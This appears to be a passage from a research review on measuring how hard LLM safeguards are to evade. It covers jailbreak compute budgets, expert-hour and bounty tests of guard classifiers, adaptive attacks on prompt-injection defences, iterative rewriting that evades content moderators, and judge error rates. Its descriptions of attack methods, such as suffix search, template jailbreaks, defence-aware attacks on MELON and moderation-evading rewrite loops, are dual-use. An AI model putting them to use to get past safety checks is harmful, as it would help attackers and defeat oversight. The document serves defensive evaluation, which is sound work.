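Let R(λ) be the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within λ steps, and let C(λ) be the average computing spent per request by then. The attack on a request stops as soon as it succeeds, so easy requests add little to the average. The risk-compute curve plots R(λ) against C(λ) as λ grows, and Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise it with two numbers:

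C@0.5 = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5,

AE = (area under the curve) / C(λ_max).

One measure is the compute an attack needs to reach 50% risk, which is set to infinity if the attack never reaches that level. A second is average efficiency, the risk an attacker gains per unit of compute.

Suppose an attacker tries four requests, with up to four steps on each, and every step uses 10 TFLOPs. One request succeeds at step 1, one at step 2, one at step 4 and one never does. After two steps, half the requests have succeeded and the attacker has used 10, 20, 20 and 20 TFLOPs on the four requests, so the compute to 50% risk is the average, 17.5 TFLOPs. After four steps, the risk is 75% and the average is 27.5 TFLOPs. The area under the curve of risk against average compute, from the first step to the fourth, is 8.4. Dividing that by 27.5 gives an efficiency of 0.31.

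That 0.31 is an average risk, because dividing risk times compute by compute leaves only risk. The published efficiencies are in risk per TFLOP, so the calculation behind them must differ from the formula. The compute to 50% risk is easier to interpret, but it isn't the compute needed per success. In the example, the attacker used 70 TFLOPs on the first two steps and had two successes, which is 35 TFLOPs per success. By the same reasoning, 521 TFLOPs per request comes to roughly 1,000 per success.

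### Robustness at each stage of training

The makers of Tulu 3, a family of open models, released a version after each stage of training. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the 8-billion-parameter versions with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, allowing ten steps per request. The table gives the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Latest stage of training | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
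|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Direct preference optimisation | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model much harder to attack, and the later stages undid part of the gain. An attacker with a free choice will use the method that takes the fewest resources, which is JailBroken in every row. With that method, attacking the finished model, which is the one developers normally release, takes nearly three times the resources needed for the base model but only half those needed for the version after supervised fine-tuning.

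The last two GCG figures are too close to rank, because their margins of error overlap and their order reversed when the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 requests from another dataset. The drop after supervised fine-tuning appeared in both experiments. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that the final stage, which rewards answers as simply right or wrong, did little to reinforce refusals. They didn't test either explanation, and they followed only one model family through its training.

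They also compared sizes within the Qwen2.5 family. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk twentyfold under GCG but only 2.8-fold under JailBroken, and they conclude that size protects mainly against attacks that use a lot of compute. Part of this difference arises because they measure compute rather than attack steps. A larger target takes more compute to run, so by their accounting a GCG step uses about five times as much on the larger model. A JailBroken step consists mostly of judging and uses only about 10% more. Measured in steps, reaching 50% risk on the larger model took roughly four times as many under GCG and two and a half times as many under JailBroken.

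### Safety training that made one attack easier

The study included two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of which had been through extra reinforcement learning for safety.

| Attack | Original model | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | not reached (36%) | 189.0 (67%) |
| PAIR | 31.3 (98%) | 44.8 (75%) |
| JailBroken | 21.2 (86%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The safety training raised the cost of PAIR and JailBroken but nearly doubled GCG's success rate. The pattern was the same on the second dataset, where GCG's success rate rose from 28% to 63%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces odd strings of tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because Paulus and colleagues also trained their defender on readable attacks, and it became more resistant to GCG.

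The new weakness to GCG makes little difference to an attacker who can use any of the three methods, because JailBroken is still far cheaper. The price of the cheapest attack rose by about 16%. GCG would matter more if the operator added a filter that recognised the standard templates.

Results also differed by topic, which the average does not show. On the safety-trained model, JailBroken needed about five times as much computing to reach 50% risk for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the attacker gained more per unit of computing, on average, after the safety training than before it.

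### How much weight the compute figures can bear

"Not reached" means only that the attack didn't reach 50% success within ten steps. After supervised fine-tuning, GCG had succeeded on 31% of requests by the tenth step, and the data don't rule out 50% by the thirtieth. The 521.2 and 503.6 figures come from near the end of the budget, when success had barely passed 50%. A slightly shorter test would have put "not reached" in those cells too, making the later stages of training look better.

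All of these budgets are also tiny. Running ten GCG steps on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. The other two attacks took less than 20 seconds per request. A few minutes of computing won't deter anybody, so these numbers are useful for ranking models and attacks but don't show that any model is hard to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, no hosted commercial model, and no attack redesigned for a particular defence.

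A single model judged every reply. The researchers gave it the edited request but not the original, so it couldn't check whether the two had the same purpose. One success they print as an example is a harmless answer to a question about sharing open-source software, which PAIR had reached by rewriting the request until nothing harmful was left. Some of PAIR's measured success may therefore come from requests that had lost their original purpose.

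An attacker can also do the compute-heavy part of the search on a different, smaller model and then send only a few queries to the real target. When Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and sent the resulting prompts to Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests in one dataset and 6% in another. Running more steps on the small model soon stopped helping.

The largest omission is human insight. JailBroken's total is so low because it uses templates that other people had already devised, and the total excludes the time they spent.

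### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures human effort directly. It records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests took an expert 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

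However, those two times measure different kinds of work. On the first system, the expert looked up a publicly known weakness and applied it, but on the second they had to invent a new method. The 10 minutes leave out the time the original discoverer spent finding the weakness, so part of the fortyfold difference may reflect what was already public when each test began.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the stronger results mainly to the effort developers put into their safeguards, and that effort is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) said that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. In 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop a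 universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

### Bounties for breaking Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published a larger body of evidence about its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models trained on artificial examples that follow a written set of rules. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe four versions:

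- The oldest uses one guard for the prompt and another for the reply.
- The exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt, which makes coded language easier to recognise.
- The two-stage system screens everything with a small guard and sends suspicious exchanges to a better one.
- The production system replaces the small guard with a linear classifier on the main model's own internal states, which adds almost no computing.

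Anthropic invited outsiders to attack each version and paid up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. The attackers had to find one method that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as well as an unprotected model would, according to an automated marking scheme.

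| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing, relative to the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 28% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

The production system has the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, but that rate rests on a single discovery. Even if the system were no better than the oldest one, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The rates are also harder to compare because Anthropic changed the payment rules and half the questions before testing the last two systems. The savings in computing and the low refusal rate are much better established. In a month-long trial, the production system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

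Four methods got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One method did the same against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme did so against either of the last two systems, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts on the production system. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

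### What hours and bounties measure, and what they miss

The 1,736 hours are a total for all participants, and people working separately probably repeated one another's failures. One skilled person might still be able to find a universal jailbreak of the production system in 60 hours. The participants didn't find one, but a failed search can't show how much more work would have been enough.

Averages over successful attacks also leave out the time spent on failed ones. Suppose ten people try to break a safeguard. Two succeed, after 20 and 40 hours, and the other eight give up after 50 hours each. The successful attacks took 30 hours on average, but the group spent 460 hours in total, or 230 per success. Someone hiring attackers without knowing who will succeed should expect to pay for closer to 230 hours. The production system shows the same gap. The finder of its one high-risk vulnerability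 spent 30 hours, while all participants together spent 1,736. The finder reported the 30 hours, and Anthropic estimated the total from its logs.

Counting the hours an attack takes captures ingenuity that counting calculations misses, but an hour of an expert's time isn't a fixed unit. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its own staff. Automation can also replace those hours altogether. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search against classifiers that Anthropic had deployed. On the three protected models, 92% to 100% of attempts with 25 harmful biology prompts then got past the classifier. For an attacker who has such a tool, the relevant measure is queries and computing rather than the time a person would have needed.

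A bounty gives a rough idea of what people will accept for a success. If somebody claims $35,000, they probably valued their effort at less than that. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, because the people able to collect it may have had better-paid work or never heard of it. Unlike a criminal, Anthropic's participants had free access in the later campaigns, sample questions with marking schemes, and no reason to fear a ban or prosecution. A real attack would therefore involve more expense, effort and risk than the test. But some attackers would value success at far more than any bounty.

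In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models on chemical, biological and cyber attacks and estimated in dollars what it would cost to break them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took less than $300 to break. The lower figures are upper bounds on what an attacker needs to spend. The $14,000 figure applies only to the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a better method might cost less.

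Many attackers also don't need a universal jailbreak. Franco's automated search got harmful answers from Fable 5 on 5% of requests, and a particular attacker might want only one of those answers.

### Worse answers as a cost

An attacker may get past a safeguard and still receive a poor answer, because disguising a request can make it harder for the model to answer well. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise both the request and the reply, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. It scored 32.3% with the first attack, not far above the 25% that guessing would give, and 49% with the second.

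These losses compound if the attacker needs several correct answers. If errors are independent, the chance of getting five right in a row is 22% at the normal score and about 0.4% at a score of 32.3%. The attacker may also be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology, and tried ten ways of asking to get the best result from each. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with the most time to think. A stronger model can decode a complicated disguise and still have capacity left to answer the question.

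Jailbreaks still make models perform worse on some tasks. Performance fell more on questions that require reasoning than on questions of fact, and longer jailbreaks reduced it more than shorter ones. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average. The main tests used multiple-choice questions, so they may underestimate the difficulty of a long project.

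Zhu and colleagues found that the attempts in their automated search that evaded the classifier most strongly reduced the model's accuracy no more than the weaker ones did. They checked this on only one model with one set of questions, but the same search was among the attacks that reduced accuracy least on four of the five models, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. They recommend that developers not count on evasion making answers meaningfully worse when they argue that a model is safe to release.

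### When a higher cost deters

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender doesn't need perfect robustness, because making attacks take enough time or money to deter realistic attackers could work as well as making them fail. Hardt and colleagues' game relies on the same reasoning. This reasoning fits an attacker who wants something of modest value, works alone and can get it elsewhere, such as someone who won't spend seven hours getting help with a single scam email.

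Sharing a bypass weakens the argument, because one person pays to find it and others can then use it. Suppose a bypass costs $14,000 to find and is worth $100 to each user. Someone who wants it only for their own use has no reason to look for it. If 200 people can use it before the developer repairs the safeguard, it is worth $20,000 in total, and somebody could profit by finding it and selling it. AISI's 10-minute result shows how little time the next attacker needs to exploit a known weakness. To deter attackers, a developer therefore has to limit how many people can use a bypass, mostly by repairing the safeguard quickly, which isn't possible for a model whose weights are public.

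The cost of finding a bypass also has to be compared with what it unlocks, which is changing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, took control of a simulated company network. The median run cost $168. Real companies may be considerably harder targets, because the simulated network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended. But if a bypass gave criminals anything like that ability, running the model would cost them very little, and $14,000 for the bypass could be a reasonable investment.

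Raising the cost of an evasion may do little to reduce very severe harms, because the attackers with the least money and patience give up first and those who remain may be the most dangerous. If 99 out of 100 attackers give up but the last is a well-funded group trying to make a weapon, the expected damage may hardly change. A threshold of 50% risk is also far too high for such cases, since one complete answer could be enough. Ehghaghi and colleagues allow other thresholds, and the relevant figure here would be the cost of the first success by the cheapest known method. They also acknowledge that their measure treats every success as equally harmful.

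Making a safeguard harder to evade can delay attackers even when it doesn't deter them. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it in practice. Governments and companies can use that time to strengthen other protections. The safeguard alone doesn't determine how long they have, because the cost of building a model with the same capability has historically fallen quickly, and an attacker may eventually find it easier to use an unprotected model.

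## Testing a safeguard against an attacker who adapts to it

Any estimate of how hard a safeguard is to evade depends on the attack used to test it. A safeguard tested only against weak attacks will seem harder to evade than it is, so testers need an attacker who adapts to it.

### Twelve defences that had passed their own tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported attacks on 12 published defences. The developers of most of these defences had measured attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tailored an attack to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

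Some of the defences protect against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model handles for somebody else, such as an email.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording around the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tried, 96% |
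| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | attacker's task done with over 80% accuracy, 95% |

Many developers had tested their defences only on fixed sets of old attack prompts. AgentDojo, a public test for models that use tools, includes such a set. Its attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. Attacks found by search then succeeded against these same defences in at least 95% of cases.

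Other developers had run an automated search, usually GCG, but with little compute and without adapting it to the safeguard. GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model start to comply. Its objective doesn't include getting past a detector, so it may keep proposing suffixes that the detector catches. It is also slow. Its standard settings use 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short suffix, so testers have good reason to stop early.

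A list of old attacks is even less informative if the model was trained on known attacks. If the test prompts resemble the training prompts, a low attack success rate mostly shows that the model has learned to recognise such prompts. Nasr and colleagues point to research on image classifiers, where training on attacks produced real robustness only when the trainers searched for new attacks as the model changed.

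The researchers used four kinds of search. One follows gradients, which requires the model's weights. Another trains a language model by reinforcement learning to propose better attacks. A third keeps the most promising attempts and has a language model vary them. The fourth relies on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they expected to work best, and they checked every success by hand. Because the methods and test sets differ, the rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences.

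The competition also showed that automated search misses some attacks that work. On selected scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. A defence can therefore withstand a good search and still have weaknesses that somebody will find. Because the comparison is between hundreds of people and one program, it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the search.

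MELON, a defence against hidden instructions, was easier to defeat when the attacker knew how it worked. It runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless dummy request. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to hidden instructions. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design. When the researchers supplied a full description of the defence, the search soon found attacks that took effect only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%. A developer who kept the design from the testers would have overestimated the protection MELON provides.

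Nasr and colleagues did not limit the computing power used in their attacks, because they wanted to know whether a successful attack existed, not how much work finding one took. Their results therefore refute the claims of near-zero attack success, but a defence that fails this test could still slow an attacker who has little time. The researchers consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

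### What an attacker learns from a refusal

An attacker with more attempts should succeed more often even without learning anything. The experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the effect of extra attempts from the effect of learning.

The study used 21 scenarios in which a model does a job and the attacker controls part of what it reads. In one, the model decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. A program then checks whether the model broke a stated rule. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, with five battles per scenario for each pairing, or 945 in all. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read all earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round.

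| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds | 95% interval for 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 5.4–11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 6.8–13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.1–21.4% |

Both success rates come from the same recorded battles, so the only difference is where the counting stops. A tester who stopped after one round would have called all three models almost perfectly secure. Success was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published for the machine learning conference ICML gives 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. The figures in the table come from the full paper.)

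The researchers tested how much attackers gained from seeing earlier exchanges. On three scenarios, attackers who could read their own past attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers who could read neither won none of 36, although they also had 15 attempts. Repetition alone evidently did little here, but with only 36 battles, the true win rate without history could be as high as about 10%.

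A much larger test concerns models that moderate online posts. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) collects 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms, all of which got past the platforms' moderation until users reported them. The posts advertised outside contacts, promoted gambling or fraud, abused people, contained pornography or spammed the site. Their writers had already disguised them, for instance with characters that sound like the intended ones.

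The researchers sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25, each with a similar meaning and a similar disguise. They then looked for one rewriting strategy per cluster, in 12 rounds:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the cluster according to the current strategy.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. Another call to the language model scores how much of the harmful meaning is left.
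4. The language model reads all of this and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if the cluster's total score goes up.

The search is for a recipe that many people could reuse, which is harder than getting a single post through but closer to how evasion spreads on a platform. To compare this with one-shot testing, the researchers also had the same moderators judge the posts without rewriting.

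| Moderator | Harmful posts missed, unchanged | Success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The rates for unchanged posts are high because the researchers chose posts that had already fooled a moderation system, so we can't conclude that GPT-5.5 misses nearly a third of ordinary harmful posts. The increase from unchanged to disguised posts is more informative, since each moderator had the same instructions in both tests. Most of the increase came in the early rounds, and the success rates then levelled off. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average success rate of 62.5%, and pornography was the easiest, with 91.7%.

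Further training on fixed examples helped little. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on 5,000 labelled posts from a working moderation platform, then reran the whole search against each. The attack's success rate against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 92.2% to 89.1%, mainly because the model got better at catching pornography. The rate rose from 91.2% to 91.4% against the 8-billion-parameter version and from 90.6% to 92.5% against DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The training was fairly light and involved no attacker, so this test provides little evidence about methods like AdvGame and MAGIC that train against one.

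### A weak attacker makes a safeguard look strong

In the main EvoHarmBench tests, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did all the rewriting, scoring and planning. The researchers chose it partly because it is less cautious than the leading models. They then repeated the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro with other models in DeepSeek's role.

| Who attacks Gemini 3.1 Pro | Success |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
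| Nobody (posts sent unchanged) | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, 12.3% of attempts got past Gemini, about a third of the rate for unchanged posts. This makes Gemini look more secure than it is, because GPT-5.5 refused the task, cleaned up the post or returned a warning in 79.5% of cases. The 12.3% therefore reflects GPT-5.5's own safeguards as much as Gemini's. Qwen3-32B could run the search, but it barely improved on the original posts.

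Gilmer and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a defence does better against an attacker who should be stronger, and that warning applies here. Testers can guard against this problem by including the unchanged request in every attack and counting the safeguard as beaten on a request if any method gets it through. By that rule, the 80.3% average is a little low, because some posts that got through in their original form may have been blocked after rewriting.

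Using several attackers also helps. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. Together they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks on each defender as the best single attacker did, though with three times as many battles. In a scenario about a merchant in a game, Opus won none of its 15 battles, while the other two won 12 of 30. When the researchers later ran more battles in that scenario, Opus won 10 of 45, so its first 15 battles had understated its ability to win there.

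Attacks that work on one model often fail on another, which limits what testers can learn from a stored collection of attacks. When Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 battles that the attacker won, the inputs worked again 67% of the time against the same defender and 12% of the time against a different one. Strategies for evading moderation transferred better. About half of the rewrites that the EvoHarmBench search developed against one leading moderator also got past another with their meaning intact. But these moderators miss more than 30% of the posts even without rewriting, so the search for a strategy added less than this result suggests.

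The test also has to copy how the defender is set up. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds, the attacker's wins fell from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. With new instructions written for a defender with a memory, the attacker won only 8 of 54. An attacker could have kept the old instructions, so 17 is the better estimate of the risk. Tailoring an attack to a defence doesn't always make it stronger, and a tester who reported only the tailored attack would have reported about half as many wins.

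### Whether the harmful meaning survived

A moderator should pass a gambling advertisement that someone has rewritten into a weather report. EvoHarmBench therefore gives credit only for rewrites that keep their harmful meaning. Let b be 1 if the moderator passes a rewrite and 0 if it blocks it, and let c be the model's score, from 0 to 1, for how much of the harmful meaning a reader could still recognise. The score of a strategy is the average of

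b × c

over the cluster. For the published success rates, a rewrite counts only if b is 1 and c is at least 0.5.

Suppose a cluster has four posts. The moderator passes three rewrites, with meaning scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and blocks the fourth, which has a meaning score of 1. The blocked rewrite counts as 0, so the strategy's score is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0)/4, or 0.425. The success rate is 50%, because the third rewrite got through only by losing most of its meaning and so doesn't count. Without the meaning check, the rate would have been 75%.

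This works only if c is accurate, and Jian and colleagues deserve credit for testing it. People labelled 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. Of the 272 that the model had scored at 0.5 or above, they judged 228 still harmful, or 83.8%. Of the 166 that it had scored lower, they judged 128 still harmful, or 77.1%. The score therefore barely separates rewrites that kept their meaning from those that lost it. (The counts also don't quite fit the described design, which drew only 260 rewrites with scores of at least 0.5.)

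The reported success rates could be too high as well as too low. The researchers call them a conservative lower bound because the score misses many rewrites that people recognise as harmful, but about 16% of the rewrites it counts are not harmful by the same human standard. If these error rates hold for the leading models, only 67 of the 80.3 percentage points are real successes. For the remaining 19.7% of posts, the moderator blocked some rewrites and others passed with a low score. If all of them had passed, people would have recognised about 77% as harmful, which would add 15 points. The true average therefore lies between about 67% and 83%. Even 67% is far above the 38.4% for unchanged posts, so the main finding still holds.

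The error could also be larger in the final rounds than a random check would show. The same model writes and scores the rewrites, and the search keeps the highest-scoring strategies, so over 12 rounds it favours strategies that the model scores too highly.

### What fifty prompts can show

Most researchers can't run a competition with 500 people, but a small adaptive test is still useful. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) includes one for its new filter, LADE.

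Before a model starts its reply, LADE checks the probabilities the model gives to possible first tokens. It uses the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless requests. It compares their probabilities for a new request with those for a stored set of harmful requests, and blocks the new request if its average distance from the five nearest stored requests is at or below a threshold.

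LADE caught every prompt when tested against ordinary GCG. The researchers then gave the attacker complete knowledge of LADE, including its threshold. The suffix now had to push the distance above that threshold while still making the model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, begin a harmful reply. The search tried 128 candidates at each of 200 steps, or 25,600 for each of 50 prompts. LADE caught 24 of the 50. In similar attacks on four guard models, WildGuard caught 11 and the others caught at most one each.

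A different set of 50 prompts would have given a somewhat different result. One standard allowance for this is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p at 0.48 and n at 50, it runs from roughly 35% to 61%. LADE might therefore catch only a third of such attacks, or it might catch well over half. Cutting the interval to half its width would take about 200 prompts. For WildGuard's 11 out of 50, the interval is 13% to 35%, so LADE's lead in this test is unlikely to be luck.

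The interval accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for the chance that somebody finds a better attack. Lee and colleagues found one after they built an extended version of LADE that also stores examples of past evasions. They optimised a new attack against this version, which cut its detection rate from 96% to 48%. When they used the same attack on the original LADE, the rate fell to 24%, well outside the interval from the first attack.

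The filter caught 24 of the 50 prompts. The other 26 weren't necessarily successful jailbreaks, because Llama-3 may have refused some of them or given a useless reply. The attack's success rate was therefore at most 52%.

Storing past evasions also raised the share of harmless queries that LADE blocked, from 2.22% to 5.42% on a test with ordinary queries. The share depends on the model too. On Llama-3, the standard version of LADE blocked none of 750 harmless questions about computer security and 3.9% of 1,000 about health. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 10.1% and 12.8%. An operator who wants to protect Mistral would need an attack result for Mistral at the threshold that produced these rates, because a looser threshold would block fewer harmless questions but also make attacks easier.

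### How judge errors accumulate

An adaptive attacker makes many attempts, and each one gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a success in a share f of failed attempts, and its errors are independent. Over n attempts at one request, the probability of at least one false report is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 2% and n at 100, this is 87%. A tester who makes 100 attempts at each of 50 requests on a perfectly safe model would therefore record about 43 false successes on average. With one attempt at each request, the same judge would produce about one. The apparent success rate would rise steeply with the attempt budget, as it does for a weak safeguard. To keep the false rate below 5% over 100 attempts, the judge could be wrong on only about one in 2,000 failed attempts.

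A judge's errors are rarely independent. If the model sends the same stock refusal every time, a consistent judge will be right every time or wrong every time, so the false rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The rate can also grow faster than predicted when the judge's score guides the search, because the attacker drifts towards replies that fool the judge, whether or not they contain anything harmful. Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic judges can themselves be fooled by adversarial examples, which is why their manual checks matter so much.

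Over many attempts, missed successes distort the result less than false alarms do. Suppose a real attack succeeds in 1% of attempts and the judge detects 82% of the successes, as Boreiko and colleagues' judge did. In 100 attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and the judge has a 56% chance of detecting at least one success. A judge that misses one success can still detect a later one, but nothing later in the test corrects a false alarm.

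Rechecking every apparent success is therefore far more useful than rechecking every reply. If a second judge is also wrong 2% of the time, independently of the first, both are wrong on only 0.04% of failed attempts. The chance of at least one false success in 100 failed attempts then drops from 87% to about 4%. Two language models may well make the same mistakes, so people should read at least a sample. The number of judges who must agree can also change the result a great deal, as it did in Franco's study.

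Agreement between judges is only limited evidence that their results are accurate. Lee and colleagues compared their usual judge with three others on the same 467 replies to harmful queries, and each of the three agreed with it on 85% to 91% of the replies. In a test with ordinary harmful queries and no attack, the four judges' estimates of the share of harmful answers that LADE let through ranged from 2.0% to 2.8%. However, a judge with a 2% false alarm rate would give a figure of about 2% even if the true share were zero.

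A program that checks for a fixed rule is more predictable than a language model, but its results depend on how someone writes the rule. In Jain and colleagues' 945 battles, the attacker succeeded 108 times under the main rules and 152 times under a broader rule that also covered forbidden text in refusals and quotations. Some of the additional cases were real disclosures that the main rules had missed. In others, the defender only repeated a phrase that the attacker had supplied. The main rules also treated approvals of insecure code as successes even when the attacker had repaired the code first. Excluding replies that mentioned repairs reduced the count from 108 to 97.

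### What a test should report

A success rate by itself doesn't tell an operator whether a safeguard will hold against the attackers who matter. These studies suggest what else a report needs:

- **The attacker's knowledge and budget.** The report should state what the attacker could see, how many attempts and how much computing or human time it had, and which model or people did the searching. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the target, the choice of attacking model alone moved the result from 12% to 73%.
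- **Success at several budgets.** A single rate at the end hides whether the curve was flat or still rising. Someone worried about casual users needs the rate after one or two attempts, and someone worried about a determined group needs the far end.
- **A check that the purpose survived.** The judge should see the original request as well as the edited one, and the report should say how it decided.
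- **Over-refusal at the same threshold.** The harmless test should include requests that resemble harmful ones, since those are the first to suffer.
- **The judge's error rates.** People should measure false alarms and misses separately, on replies that the attack itself produced.
- **Intervals, including for zero.** As a rule of thumb, no successes in n independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/n. A perfect score on 50 requests still allows a rate of about 6%.

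None of the four studies supplies everything on this list in its main adaptive results.

| Item | Nasr and colleagues | Jian and colleagues | Jain and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and budget | knowledge stated, computing left unlimited | yes | yes | yes |
| Success at several budgets | final rates only | yes, by round | yes, by round | one budget |
| Purpose survived | successes checked by hand | scored by a model | fixed rules | not checked in the replies |
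| Over-refusal | some false alarm rates for the defences | no | only on other tasks | yes, in separate tests |
| Judge errors | no rates, but a check by hand | yes, on 438 rewrites | effect of other rules | agreement between judges only |
| Intervals | no | no | yes | not for the adaptive test |

The missing over-refusal test matters most for EvoHarmBench, because it affects how to read the ranking. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest unchanged posts, but that may be because it blocks more posts of every kind. Jian and colleagues say that their benchmark doesn't measure false alarms and shouldn't replace a balanced test of moderation. Jain and colleagues have data on harmless tasks, but it comes from a competition in which other people's systems ran on a different model, so it can't show what the three defenders in their main experiment would have refused.

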